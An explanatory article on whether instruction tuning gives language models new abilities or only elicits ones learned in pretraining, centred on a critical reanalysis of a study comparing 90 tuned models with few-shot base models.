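# Whether instruction tuning adds capabilities beyond a base model's in-context learning

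## Base models, in-context learning and instruction tuning

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of web pages, books and computer code. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has not been separately trained to carry out requests. Instruction tuning is supervised training of the base model on pairs of instructions and good responses, and it produces a tuned model. Post-training refers to all training after pretraining, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

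An instruction-tuned model will translate a sentence or judge an argument when a user asks. Its base model often fails at the same request but succeeds when the prompt includes a few worked examples. This is in-context learning, in which the model does a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In-context learning makes it hard to tell whether tuning gave the model new abilities or only made existing ones easier to use.

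### What a base model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a set of slides on post-training, puts the usual amount of pretraining text at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens. At each position t in that text the network computes p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the probability of the token that really comes next, given the tokens before it. Here θ stands for the weights. Training adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss

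L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which is low when the model gave the actual text a high probability.

A base model produces a likely continuation of its prompt, which may not be a useful answer. The same slides show the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then going on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The continuation was accurate, but most of it was useless to someone who wanted a name. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, describes how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with further requests, to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained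 that the model continues the words as if they were on a random webpage. If that page were a list of essay topics, more requests would follow the first.

Small changes in wording can therefore determine whether a base model's knowledge appears in its output. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a prompt ending "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". A base model may well continue with "Paris", because text in that format is common. The model is less likely to produce the requested output if the user asks for only a single data field with an exact label, because pretraining did not specifically penalize ignoring such a constraint.

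The distinction between base and tuned models has also become less clear since GPT-3. Raschka points out that pretraining data can contain instructions with their answers, and *Lecture 1* notes that base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, a late phase of training on selected text. Results from a 2020 base model may therefore not apply to a recent one.

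### One task in three forms

Take the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, which researchers call natural language inference or entailment. A zero-shot prompt contains the request and no worked examples:

> Does sentence A imply sentence B? Sentence A: The storm kept every ferry in port. Sentence B: No ferry sailed.

The right answer is yes. A base model might give it, but it might also add a sentence C, or set another exercise of the same kind. A few-shot prompt puts solved cases in front of the new one:

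> Sentence A: Mira bought a green bicycle. Sentence B: Mira bought a bicycle. Implied: yes
>
> Sentence A: Some guests left early. Sentence B: All the guests left early. Implied: no
>
> Sentence A: The storm kept every ferry in port. Sentence B: No ferry sailed. Implied:

Now "yes" and "no" are by far the most likely next words, and the examples also give evidence of what the words stand for. The model still has to relate the two sentences to choose correctly. Researchers haven't settled how a network does this. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, note that several groups describe in-context learning as a form of gradient descent within the network's computation, and that others have found contradictory evidence.

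An instruction-tuning example consists of a request together with the response that the model should learn to produce:

> Input: Read the two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. The storm kept every ferry in port. No ferry sailed. Choose from: yes, no.
>
> Target response: yes

Researchers can produce such pairs in bulk from existing datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) converted 62 datasets this way to train a model called FLAN. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of these reversed the task, so a dataset of labelled film reviews also yielded requests to write a review. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they appended the list of options.

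Scores on tasks like this one mean little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. Chance is 50% for two equally common answers, a third for three, and practically zero when the model has to write out a long number. Bigoulaeva and colleagues count a task as solvable when a model scores significantly above this baseline. Whether a score is significant depends partly on the size of the test. On 100 yes-or-no questions, guessing has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a score of 55% is weak evidence that the model is doing better than guessing, while 65% is strong evidence. Solvability also depends on how the model is set up, since the same base model can score at chance on the plain request about the ferries and well above it on the few-shot version.

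### What tuning does to the weights

Instruction tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually keeps next-token prediction as its objective. In the common recipe the loss covers only the response. For an instruction x and a target response y it is

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Suppose the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 after the ferry request. The loss is then −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training software computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps on many examples, the probability might rise to 0.9 and the loss fall to about 0.11. Few-shot prompting can also raise the probability, but its effect ends with the prompt, whereas changes to the weights persist. They also affect requests outside the training set, because the same weights process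 every prompt.

Wei and colleagues tested for that wider effect with held-out tasks, which had no examples in the tuning data. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by task type. Before testing a model on entailment, for example, they removed every entailment dataset from its tuning data, along with the paraphrase datasets, which resemble entailment.

Tuning can lower the loss in two ways. The network may already compare sentences competently when a prompt contains solved examples, and tuning may lead it to run the same computation on a request without examples. Or tuning may improve the comparison itself. Both changes raise the probability of "yes", so researchers cannot tell them apart from the training objective alone and have to test the base model under other conditions.

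Preference training, another kind of post-training, uses comparisons between responses, made by people or another model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned successor to GPT-3. The team first trained GPT-3 on written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to give each response a score r. For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the model trained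 on demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning with checked answers replaces the preference score with a test of correctness. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem or programming exercise, a program checks the final number or runs the code, and the update makes the successful solutions more probable. The model is therefore learning from text it produced itself. In instruction tuning, the target text comes from outside the model and can contain facts or methods that the base model would never have written. Instruction tuning could therefore add something new, whether or not it does in practice.

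Developers now tend to combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the openly released model of that name, describes supervised tuning, then direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning. When the final model outperforms its base model, the difference reflects all three stages. Isolating the effect of instruction tuning requires comparing the base model with the checkpoint saved after supervised tuning.

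### Two positions

One position is that instruction tuning teaches a model to use capabilities it gained in pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found difficult to bring out by prompting. This is usually called elicitation, which means making reliable a behaviour that the base model could already produce. OpenAI argued that its procedure had a limited ability to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

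*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) generalized the idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis. It states that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning the later tuning, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes forum quarrels, encyclopedia entries and step-by-step answers, and on this view tuning mainly selects the step-by-step answers. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model, and they tested this with 1,000. Success with a small set would not prove the hypothesis, though, because a small set could be enough for good conversation while a large one would still improve mathematics.

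The opposing position is that tuning also adds skill or knowledge. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, report that a handful of examples teaches a model the right style for mathematics problems and for questions that require linking several facts, but its accuracy keeps improving with more examples. They also find that suitable post-training makes a model much better at using knowledge that was absent from pretraining, and they call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It isolates the part of the tuning that it classes as superficial and adds only that part to the base model. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the model still fell short of the fully tuned one on school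 mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

Neither side's opening argument is decisive. A share as small as OpenAI's 2% limits how much tuning can teach, but a narrow skill may need very little data. Wei and colleagues tuned FLAN for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens against 2.49 trillion in pretraining. That is roughly one part in ten thousand, but still a great deal of practice at a few dozen tasks. The proportions have also been shifting. The Olmo 3 team spent about nine days on post-training and describes its share of the computing time as non-trivial, although pretraining took most of the time and some of those days were spent on repeated runs to find good settings. A model whose accuracy on mathematics problems rises from 20% to 50% may have been able to produce many of the additional correct answers before tuning. Better scores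 alone therefore do not establish capability creation, the stronger claim that tuning makes a model do what its base model could not produce under any feasible prompt or number of samples.

Many practitioners take an intermediate view. Raschka, for example, says that most of a model's underlying knowledge comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning makes it easier to elicit, but that supervised tuning can also teach narrow facts or skills.

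### Three meanings of "the base model has the capability"

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain that the hypothesis does not define "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely, so its supporters cite unrelated kinds of evidence and its critics attack their own interpretations of it. They name Raghavendra and colleagues among those critics, along with Lambert (2025) in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, both assume that a model that already has a capability should reach its best score after very little tuning.

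Experimenters have used at least three tests:

- **Few-shot test:** the base model scores above chance when its prompt contains worked examples.
- **Sampling test:** the base model produces a correct answer at least once in some number of attempts, a rate that researchers call pass@k for k attempts.
- **Added-information test:** the base model reaches a stated score after someone supplies a small amount of information, as a prompt, a few training examples or a small change to the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the amount by the length of the shortest program that does the job with the model's help.

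A base model's score can vary widely depending on how it is tested, as an invented task shows. A parcel firm sends each parcel to one of four depots, determined by adding up the digits of its five-digit parcel number and taking the remainder after dividing by four. With ten sorted parcels in its prompt, a base model picks the right depot for 26% of new ones, where chance is 25%. Given 20 attempts at each parcel, it names the right depot at least once for 99.7% of them. When the prompt states the rule in one sentence, the model gets 92% right on the first attempt.

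This model fails the few-shot test for sorting parcels. It passes the sampling test, but so would blind guessing, since 1 − 0.75^20 is also 99.7%; repeated sampling is informative only where a lucky guess is rare. It also passes the added-information test, which is better evidence of capability because the model could evidently do the arithmetic and lacked only the rule. Suppose the firm tunes the model on several thousand sorted parcels, and the tuned model sorts 92% correctly on a plain request. Given the same results, a researcher who relies on the few-shot test will report a new capability, while one who measures added information will report elicitation.

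The verdicts change if the depots instead follow an arbitrary list of all 100,000 parcel numbers, which no sentence can convey. Each choice among four depots takes two bits, so the complete list takes about 25 kilobytes. A model that learned the list in tuning would have gained knowledge that was not in its pretraining, yet the base model would still have counted as having the capability under the sampling test.

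### Why a zero-shot comparison cannot settle the question

The simplest experiment is to give a base model and its tuned version the same plain requests and compare their scores. The tuned model can score higher, say 80% to the base model's 50% on an entailment task, even if tuning hasn't made it more capable.

One cause of base models' weak zero-shot performance is the form of the request. Wei and colleagues observed that GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension, question answering and entailment, and suggested that plain requests look too little like pretraining text. They considered their own base model unsuitable for natural instructions, so they tested it with GPT-3's prompts. Their results fit this explanation, since tuning helped little on tasks that already resembled ordinary text. On seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks that only required completing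 a sentence or paragraph, their instruction-tuned model, FLAN, beat its base model on just three.

Scoring can widen the gap further. A common method compares the probabilities of the exact words "yes" and "no", but Wei and colleagues warn that a model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Suppose a base model gives 0.20 to "yes", 0.15 to "correct", 0.15 to "it does" and 0.30 to "no". The affirmative answers total 0.50, but the method records a "no" because it counts only the 0.20 for "yes". A tuned model that has learned to choose from a list of options is less likely to be misscored this way.

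Worked examples in the prompt reduce both problems and narrow the gap. In Ouyang et al., labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. The few-shot prompt accounts for the 14-point difference. The remaining preference is harder to interpret because InstructGPT had also been through reinforcement learning, and because the labelers' preferences reflected tone and obedience as well as competence.

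Even when the base model is given a few examples, its comparison with a tuned model is unequal. Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out that a handful of examples in a prompt cannot match the volume of data in instruction tuning, and that tuning on one entailment dataset is likely to help with others. A tuned model would score higher for that reason alone. They therefore use the zero-shot base model only as a control, and look at whether a tuned model does well on the same tasks as its base model does with examples.

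## The comparison of 90 tuned models with their base models

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych tuned 90 models and compared them with their base models. They gave the base models worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models only a plain request. Both kinds of model tended to do well on the same tasks. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning "does not lead to fundamentally novel capabilities", and that pretraining data limits a tuned model's abilities much as it limits the base model's.

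The study follows up *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), which the same three researchers wrote with Sheng Lu and Rachneet Sachdeva. They define an emergent ability as beating random guessing on a task the model wasn't explicitly trained for. According to the 90-model study, Lu and colleagues offered in-context learning as a simpler explanation of such results, and found that base models cannot solve certain complex tasks without examples in the prompt. Tuned models seem to be an exception, because people credit them with emergent abilities even when the prompt has no examples. The 90-model study tests whether they are an exception.

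### Models and tuning data

The team started from the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2, Meta's open model from 2023, and from Mistral 7B, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral AI. Both companies also release tuned versions, but the researchers did the tuning themselves, so they knew exactly which tasks each model was tuned on.

The team took their training data from 37 of the 62 datasets that Wei and colleagues had converted into instructions for FLAN. Larger datasets contributed more examples. They drew 20,000 examples at random from a pool of 63,556 and trained on each one once, in batches of two, for 10,000 weight updates. One run took about eight hours on a single graphics processor. Because random choices during training affect the result, they tuned the 13B model three times with different random seeds. Doing the same for the other two models would have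 cost too much.

The figure of 90 is a little misleading. The main comparison uses ten tuned models: two kinds for each of the three base models, with three seeds per kind for the 13B version. Many of the others were trained on different tuning mixes. Any conclusion about base models in general therefore rests on three models, all from 2023 and small by current standards.

### The five settings

The researchers tested each base model and its tuned versions in five ways.

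| Setting | Model that answers | Contents of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base Direct | Base model | The request alone |
| Gold Pipeline | Base model | The request and real solved examples from the task's training data |
| FLAN | Model tuned on ordinary pairs of instructions and answers | The request alone |
| SampleGen | Model tuned to write solved examples of the task before answering | The request alone |
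| SampleGen Pipeline | Base model | The request and the examples that SampleGen wrote |

Base Direct is the control. The most important comparison is between FLAN, an ordinary tuned model, and Gold Pipeline, a base model with genuine examples.

The study introduced SampleGen. Given the earlier request about the storm and the ferries, an ordinary tuned model would answer "yes", whereas SampleGen first writes two entailment problems with their answers and then answers the question. To train it, the researchers split each dataset's training data in two. They took two solved items from one part as the examples and one item from the other as the question. They used only two examples to keep training times manageable.

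The purpose was to separate identifying a task from solving it. If SampleGen writes two sensible entailment problems, it has identified the task correctly, even if its final answer is wrong. But that answer might not depend on the examples, so the researchers also gave the examples to the base model. If the base model then does well, the tuned model has supplied a usable description of the task, and the base model has solved it using that description.

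### How the team scored the answers

For most multiple-choice tasks, the team used BERTScore accuracy, following Lu and colleagues. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing numerical representations of their words, computed by a smaller language model called BERT. The scoring program treats the answer option most similar to the tested model's output as that model's choice, so an answer such as "it does" can count as a "yes". This partly solves the problem of alternative wordings that Wei and colleagues had described.

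On CoPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per question, the 13B base model scored 34% without examples and 38% with them. A model that merely lacked the ability should score near 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, so scores this low suggest a fault in the prompt or the scoring.

The team turned GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, into a multiple-choice test, so its scores are not comparable with ordinary GSM8K results for the same models. GSM8K normally asks for a number, which makes the chance level practically zero, but the published results list a chance level of 25%. One prompt in the paper's appendix asks for the average of two people's ages and lists four numbers to choose from. The scoring was also stricter here, apparently requiring an exact match. Without examples, the 13B base model got 0.7%, far below the 25% expected from random choice, so it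 must have hardly ever replied in the required form.

### What the models scored

These are Llama-2 13B's scores in per cent, averaged over the three seeds. FLAN's tuning data included MNLI, SNLI and BoolQ. StoryCloze was held out but belongs to one of FLAN's clusters of related tasks. The remaining six tasks belong to none of these clusters.

| Task | Chance | Base Direct | Gold Pipeline | SampleGen Pipeline | FLAN | SampleGen |
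|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched (entailment) | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 37.7 | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 80.7 | 87.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 82.3 | 76.5 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 63.2 | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 54.1 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
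| GSM8K (mathematics) | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| Logical Deduction (ordering objects from clues) | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 21.2 | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| Strange Stories (characters' mental states) | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 39.8 | 50.2 | 45.5 |
| Causal Judgement (who or what caused an event) | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (seven objects) | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 15.1 |

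The base model with real examples beat FLAN on all six outside tasks, by 0.8 to 7.2 points. Both models did far better than chance on SocialIQA and GSM8K and modestly better on Logical Deduction, but neither clearly beat chance on the other three. These results are the basis of the paper's strongest claim, that tuned models could solve one of these tasks only if the base model could also solve it with examples.

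The tasks in the tuning data look quite different. FLAN beat the few-shot base model by 32 points on MNLI matched and by 44 on SNLI. The authors averaged FLAN's margin over chance for three groups of tasks to show that tuning helps most where the tuning data is closest. Repeating that calculation for the few-shot base model, which they did not report, makes the contrast plainer:

| Tasks | FLAN, points above chance | Few-shot base, points above chance |
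|---|---|---|
| In the tuning data (four tasks) | 34 | 8 |
| Held out but related (three tasks) | 19 | 14 |
| Outside the tuning clusters (six tasks) | 9 | 13 |

Tuning helped almost as much as a few examples on unfamiliar tasks, and much more than examples did on tasks the model had practised. The paper acknowledges this when it says that tuning extends a base model's capabilities according to the tasks used in tuning. But the result weakens the paper's main claim, because a reader who wants to know whether tuning can make a model good at something will care mostly about the tasks it was tuned on.

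The label "solvable" also covers a wide range of accuracy. Scores on MNLI-matched change in steps of 0.04 points, which implies 2,500 test questions and a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for a model that guesses. The few-shot base model's 41.5% is therefore well above chance, and MNLI counts as solvable for both the base model and the tuned model. In practice, a model that gets 42% of three-way choices right is nearly useless, while one that gets 74% right may be worth using. On QNLI, another entailment task, the few-shot base model scored 51% and FLAN 62%, against a chance level of 50%, so the task counts as solvable only for FLAN.

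### Working out the correlation

Since a tuned model's extra practice would make a comparison of scores unfair, the authors compared rankings of tasks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and only looks at whether two models find the same tasks easier and harder. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings, through 0 for unrelated ones, to 1 for identical ones. With n tasks and no ties,

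ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a task's ranks in the two lists.

The paper's results for Llama-2 13B have 21 rows, including five text-generation tasks. The correlations that follow are recalculations from those averages and not figures quoted from the authors. StoryCloze ranks first for the few-shot base model and second for FLAN, so it adds 1 to the sum. SNLI ranks third for FLAN and sixteenth for the base model, so it adds 13², or 169. Over all 21 tasks Σd² is 498, and

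ρ = 1 − (6 × 498) / (21 × 440) ≈ 0.68.

Two unrelated rankings of 21 tasks would correlate this strongly about one time in a thousand, which agrees with the paper's report of a statistically significant correlation.

The 21 rows mix different kinds of score. Chance is 50% on a two-option test and 14% on the seven-object tracking test, and translation scores are low for almost any model of this size. Two models that guessed at random would both score higher on the two-option tests than on the tracking test. Subtracting the chance level from each score corrects for this. It leaves 15 tasks, because the five text-generation tasks have no chance level and SQuAD's listed chance level of 50% makes no sense for a score based on overlapping words. For these 15, Σd² is 184 and ρ is about 0.67, almost the same as before.

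The Base Direct condition shows why subtracting chance matters. The base model fails nearly every task in that condition, so its ranking should have little to do with FLAN's, yet their raw scores correlate at 0.46. Subtracting chance lowers the correlation to 0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero for 15 tasks. The same subtraction barely changes the correlation for the few-shot base model. The relation between what the base model does with examples and what the tuned model does without them is therefore not an artefact of mixing tests with different chance levels.

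The strength of that relation depends on the tasks. Again after subtracting chance, the correlation is about 0.89 for the six tasks outside the tuning clusters. For the other nine it is about 0.57, which is not statistically significant with so few tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from three entailment test sets, SNLI and the two from MNLI, which contribute 314 of the 498 in the sum of squares for the full list. All three come from datasets that FLAN trained on. The base model's performance with examples therefore predicts the tuned model's performance fairly well on tasks outside the tuning clusters, but much less well on those within them.

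### What the correlation leaves open

Ranks don't show how much better one model is than another. If a base model scores 40, 50 and 60% on three tasks and its tuned version scores 75, 85 and 95%, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, though the tuned model might do work that nobody would give to the base model. Comparing ranks prevents the effects of extra practice from being mistaken for a new kind of ability, as intended. But extra practice is also the most plausible way for tuning to create an ability, so a design that sets score differences aside as an unfair advantage cannot show that those differences contain nothing new.

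Some of the correlation would appear regardless of what tuning did, because some tasks are easier than others. Choosing the ending of a short story is easier than tracking seven objects through a series of swaps, for both people and language models. Much of the ranking would probably be the same for two models from different companies that share no weights. To show that a tuned model inherits its profile from its own base model, the study would need evidence that the tuned model resembles that base model more than it resembles other base models. A small test of this was possible with the three base models, but the paper doesn't include one.

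The results for Mistral 7B show that the correlation between tuned and base models' scores is not very sensitive to what tuning did. Mistral's FLAN version often surrounded its answers with other text, which the scoring program could not handle. In one published example, it chose the correct option for a mathematics problem and then added a long string of meaningless sums. In another, it printed both options, with a tick beside one and a cross beside the other. FLAN scored 1.9% on GSM8K, against 53.3% for SampleGen, which started from the same weights and trained on the same number of examples. On SNLI the two scored 25.4% and 88.8%. The researchers left Mistral out of an analysis of task similarity for this reason, but they kept it in the main correlation and reported a significant result there too. Recalculated from the published scores, Mistral's correlation between FLAN and the few-shot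 base model is about 0.55 over the 21 tasks, even though many of the FLAN scores are wrong.

Tasks on which models score at chance add little evidence either way. On Tracking Shuffled Objects, all five settings are at chance, which would happen if tuning never created abilities, but also if it could create them and this particular tuning contained nothing relevant. Strange Stories and Causal Judgement are even weaker tests. Their score increments imply about 140 and 152 questions, so guessing alone would cause a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. On Causal Judgement, all three base models and several tuned ones score exactly 46.05%, which would happen if they gave the same answer to every question. Without these three tasks, the claim that tuning unlocks no outside task depends on SocialIQA, GSM8K and Logical Deduction, none of which could have shown a new ability appearing because the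 base model could already do them to some degree.

The choice of outside tasks also limits what the experiment shows. The tuning data contained nothing close to these six tasks, so a model that solved one for the first time would have had to acquire a general skill from practising entailment, translation and reading comprehension. No tuned model did this, which is useful evidence about whether abilities spread from one kind of task to another. But the experiment does not test whether 20,000 examples of object tracking would teach a model to track objects.

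The authors note that some of the test questions may have appeared in the pretraining data of Llama-2 and Mistral. They could not rule this out because neither company has published its data, and they considered a check to be outside the scope of their work. Such contamination would probably favour their conclusion. A question that the base model had memorised would be easy for it with examples and easy for the tuned model without them. This would raise the correlation and make it look as if the pretraining data determined what both models could do.

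### Whether the few-shot base model got a fair test

The translation results suggest that the few-shot score, used so far to measure what the base model can do, is only a lower bound. With real examples in the prompt, the 13B base model had a BLEU score of 12.6 for English and German. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. With examples written by SampleGen, the base model scored 25.5, while FLAN scored 33.2. Whatever the reason for the improvement, the score with real examples understated what the base model could do. Its entailment scores could also be too low, and some of FLAN's lead on MNLI may come from a weak prompt.

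Such evidence supports the paper's conclusion, as do the GSM8K results for SampleGen Pipeline. The base model scored 52.0% on GSM8K when guided only by generated examples, slightly more than SampleGen scored when it answered the questions itself. On that task, then, the tuned model's useful contribution was to show what the task required, and the base model could supply the answers. The SocialIQA results support the conclusion less clearly, with the base model scoring 54.1% with generated examples and SampleGen scoring 62.2%. On MNLI the method fails, with scores of 37.7% for the base model and 79.5% for SampleGen.

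The study did not test tuned models with examples in the prompt. Giving examples to both tuned and base models would show whether tuning adds anything once examples have specified the task for both. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, made this comparison on one classification task. It gave base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models 32 examples each, chosen for their similarity in meaning to the case being classified, and the tuned version did better in all three families. This is weak evidence because it covers only one task, and the tuned models may have been better only at keeping to the required labels.

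In mathematics, base models can outperform their tuned versions. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested newer models on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompts, which get a model to write out its reasoning before answering. With no examples in the prompt, base models consistently beat their tuned versions, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. The tuned models matched or beat the base models only when given examples. In the 90-model study, too, FLAN did worse on GSM8K than the few-shot base model. But the 13B base model in that study got almost nothing right without examples, whereas the base models that Munjal and colleagues tested did well without any. Whether tuning appears to help therefore depends heavily on the prompt, the scoring and the generation of model.

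### Wordier prompts, Gaelic and neutral labels

The researchers ran three further checks to see whether tuned and base models react the same way when the prompt changes. They reasoned that if tuned models worked in a fundamentally different way, a harder prompt might affect them differently.

For the first check they asked ChatGPT to make the wording around SocialIQA's questions more and more convoluted, in six stages. The original simply said "Question" and "Options". By the sixth stage the prompt submitted a conundrum for the reader's "profound intellectual consideration and meticulous scrutiny". These are the scores for Llama-2 13B, where chance is 33%:

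| Prompt | Few-shot base | FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Stage 1 | 52.3 | 62.2 |
| Stage 2 | 52.1 | 61.2 |
| Stage 3 | 48.6 | 58.5 |
| Stage 4 | 48.1 | 59.6 |
| Stage 5 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Stage 6 | 48.0 | 52.8 |

The paper treats this as a continued correlation, and both columns do fall, but not in step. The base model lost 11 points at the very first stage, when FLAN lost none, and FLAN stayed ahead at every later stage after starting slightly behind. By the paper's own reasoning, this counts against its argument. The simplest interpretation is that FLAN had practised on many differently worded instructions and had learned to cope with odd phrasing. That is hardly a new ability to understand social situations, but it is more than worked examples gave the base model. SampleGen, the other tuned model, behaved more like the base model and dropped from 62.2% to 40.0% over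 the six stages.

The second check used the SocialIQA prompt translated into Scottish Gaelic, a language with little text online. Scores in every setting fell to between 33 and 35%, where chance is 33%. This fits the idea that a tuned model cannot make up for something missing from pretraining, but it is also another floor effect. The tuning data contained no Gaelic, so the result does not show whether tuning in Gaelic would have helped.

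In the third check, the team replaced informative labels with neutral ones for one seed of the 13B model on 19 tasks. In an entailment task, for example, "Premise" and "Hypothesis" became "Input 1" and "Input 2". They report that base and tuned models both performed worse, and they take this as a sign that both rely on associations from pretraining, which familiar labels help them recall. The published scores are more mixed. The few-shot base model did worse on 12 tasks, better on six and the same on one. Its score fell from 81% to 61% on StoryCloze and from 58% to 46% on GSM8K. SampleGen did worse on 11 tasks and better on eight, including StoryCloze, where it rose from 76% to 89%, and GSM8K, where it rose from 49% to 55%.

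SampleGen's score on DART, a task of turning structured data into sentences, rose from 15.7 to 51.6 with the neutral labels. The score measures the share of words in common with a reference text. A change of labels seems unlikely to have tripled the model's ability to write sentences from data. Most probably, the original format had led the model to produce output that the scoring penalised. Other low scores in the study could have similarly mundane causes, which is a reason for caution about all of these scores.

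### The step to existential risk

In its conclusion, the paper addresses the argument that language models pose an existential threat because they might solve tasks well beyond their training data. It argues that its findings, like those of Lu and colleagues, contradict this view, and it calls such concerns overstated. The paper accepts that a model that extrapolates from the entire web is powerful, but maintains that it can only extend existing patterns and cannot make truly novel inferences.

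The experiments support only part of this argument. They find that tuned models and base models have similar strengths on unpractised tasks, but they do not measure how far a base model can go beyond its pretraining data. For that, the paper relies on other research, including a survey that found no evidence that base models do more than extrapolate. A lack of evidence in a survey is a weak basis for claiming a limit, and the paper's appendix cites work suggesting that in-context learning can solve tasks that are missing from pretraining data.

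Even if a tuned model can never exceed its base model, the limit would still rise with every better base model, as it did within the study. From Llama-2 7B to Llama-2 13B, the few-shot score rose from 51.6% to 63.7% on SocialIQA and from 49.6% to 58.2% on the multiple-choice GSM8K. FLAN's scores rose too, from 48.0% to 61.1% on SocialIQA and from 39.3% to 51.0% on GSM8K. If tuned models follow their base models, as the authors argue, then larger and better-trained base models should lead to more capable tuned ones, and the results don't indicate where that would stop.

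The paper also cites failures of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's leading models of 2023 and 2024, as evidence of the limits it describes. Its evidence on planning is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning problems in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods, and used a program to check every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three specialised planning programs solved 234 within its limits of time and memory. The problems were also harder than those in PlanBench, the test that o1 had struggled with. Some of the new block-stacking problems have hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

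Familiar words explain only some of this success. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in the problems with a random string, which makes no difference to a planning program. GPT-4.1 then solved none of the problems, but GPT-5 still solved 152 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231. Gemini's written reasoning often identified a well-known puzzle despite the random names, so exposure to similar puzzles in training may have helped. But it never identified four of the eight domains, and in those Gemini solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names.

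Progress has been less even on PlanBench itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems without help, while GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided than with the paper's method, which combines a language model with a formal planning language. GPT-5.4's unreliable performance does not establish a limit on what language models in general can do.

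Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's jump is likely due to its training on problems that require reasoning. If they are right, post-training produced much of the gain. But they had no access to GPT-5's base model and could not test how well it plans when given examples, so their results cannot show that post-training created the ability to plan. Still, none of the 90 tuned models had been trained on reasoning problems in that way, so a limit observed after one pass through 20,000 instruction examples may not apply to models that were.

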